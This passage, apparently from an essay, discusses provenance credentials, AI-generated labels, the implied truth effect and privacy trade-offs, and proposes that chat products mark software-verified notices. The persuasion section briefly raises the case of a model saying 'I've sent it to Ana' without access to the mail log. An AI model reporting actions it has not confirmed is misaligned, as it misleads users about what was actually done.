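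In a chat, by contrast, most of the text comes from the model. A long conversation might contain 300 sentences from the model and two notices from the software. Labeling the model's sentences would give the user no new information, as with PatternFly's "AI" tag. It would be more useful to mark the two notices and any quotation the software had checked. None of the duties in the table requires a chat product to do that, and the EU's mark for text is read by software and isn't visible to people anyway.

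Only the rule for cameras concerns pictures that a device recorded and no model created. *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* (小寺, 2026), a report from a conference in Tokyo, describes a similar focus among broadcasters, who once hoped the standard would expose fakes and now want it to prove which footage is real. They had to change their aim because they can't count on forgers to sign their fakes. A chat product is in a better position than a broadcaster because it can identify exactly which sentences its model wrote and mark all the others.

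### What readers do with provenance and labels

Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, tested provenance information on 595 people in the United States and Britain, using social media-style images and videos. The information often made participants trust deceptive items less, especially when it revealed that an image was a composite. But when credentials appeared as incomplete or invalid, participants sometimes disbelieved honest items. The bridge picture would have the same problem if a platform resized it and kept the old manifest. If a product displays "invalid" when it merely can't match a record, users will probably think the item is fake.

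AI labels on text have weaker and less consistent effects. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a random sample of British adults and told half of them that an article was AI-generated. Those who saw the label judged the article less accurate, but the label didn't change their support for the policy the article described. Most earlier studies used volunteers from online panels rather than random samples, and their results conflict. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reviews one study in which labels lowered trust even in true headlines, because readers assumed that AI had written the whole text. It also reviews a study by Li and Yang that found no significant effect on accuracy, credibility or willingness to share.

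In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an AI had written it, some read that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. More than nine in ten of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far opinions moved.

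This is fairly strong evidence against relying on an "AI-generated" label to protect users, because the participants had noticed the label and accepted it. The finding may apply less well to statements of fact. A reader can judge an argument about student athletes without caring who wrote it, but the value of a statement like "I've sent it to Ana" depends entirely on whether the writer had access to the mail log.

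### The implied truth effect

Labels on some items also change how people see the rest. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) called this the *implied truth effect*. If a platform puts warnings on some false headlines, readers may assume that it has checked the others and found nothing wrong. In a first experiment with 5,271 people, participants judged false headlines without a warning to be more accurate when other headlines carried warnings.

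In a second experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. One group saw no marks, another saw warnings on some of the false headlines, and a third saw those warnings plus a "true" mark on some of the true headlines.

| Share of false headlines people would consider sharing | No marks | Warnings only | Warnings and "true" marks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With a warning | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
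| Without a warning | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |

The warnings made people less likely to consider sharing the headlines that had them, but more likely to consider sharing the false headlines that didn't. Whether warnings help overall depends on how many false headlines the platform catches. If the rates in the middle column held at every level of coverage, the platform would need to put warnings on about 32% of false headlines to bring sharing back down to 29.8%, the rate in the group without marks. At 10% coverage, people would consider sharing about 34% of all false headlines. This estimate overstates the danger, since readers who rarely see a warning probably infer less when one is missing, but a company shouldn't assume that a few warnings are better than none.

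PCN's warnings on flagged numbers carry the same risk, but the third group's results suggest a remedy. When some headlines carried a "true" mark, readers could see that an unmarked headline had not been checked, and the effect disappeared and even reversed slightly. A product could show both "Sent 14:02" and "No email has been sent", so that a user who sees neither knows the software has nothing to report. The experiment used headlines and hypothetical sharing decisions, though, and nobody seems to have repeated it with statements in a chat.

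### What defenders of the standard say

Supporters of Content Credentials can fairly answer that many of these complaints fault the standard for not doing something it was never meant to do. A manifest records where a file came from, and *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) notes that valid credentials don't verify that the event in a picture occurred. A real photograph of a flooded bridge can still appear with a false date and town. People also need some help recognizing artificial images. The same paper cites an experiment by Nightingale and Farid in which participants did little better than chance at telling artificial faces from real ones.

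The reply is right about the specification, but companies and campaigners haven't always kept to it. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* criticises promotional material and public statements that overstate what the technology does. Users misread the padlock as "safe" even without such claims, so they will probably read "CR" as "true" unless the words beside it are specific.

The stronger argument for credentials is that they can work even when hardly any reader opens them. A 2025 report from the EBU, an association of public broadcasters, treats credentials and better tools for journalists who check content as two complementary approaches. A picture editor might receive 200 photographs of a flood in one morning. If 20 arrive with valid credentials from an agency's cameras, the editor can spend more time checking the other 180. Readers benefit from those checks without having to click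 an icon. Platforms can use the records too, and Paquin expects them to show content of known origin more prominently.

An assistant's software could do the editor's job. When a search turns up the signed notice with 13 October and an unsigned copy with 20 October, the software can pass only the signed one to the model. The voter would be more likely to get the right date, even without knowing about the signature. The model could still turn "must reach this office" into "post the form", so the quotation box would be just as necessary.

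Favouring signed material disadvantages people who can't or shouldn't sign. A bystander whose old phone can't sign photos may have the only picture of a bridge collapse. Masnick describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a filmmaker entered her name, email address and country when she installed her editing software, and later wants to pass footage to reporters anonymously. The credentials in that footage could reveal who she is. Under the specification, people can remove sensitive details and products should make credentials optional, but the World Privacy Forum warns in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* that products could override those protections.

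The same care applies to a chat product that signs its notices so users can save them. A signed "Sent 14:02 · ana@example.com" is useful evidence in a dispute with the mail company, but it also reveals Ana's address to anyone who receives a copy.
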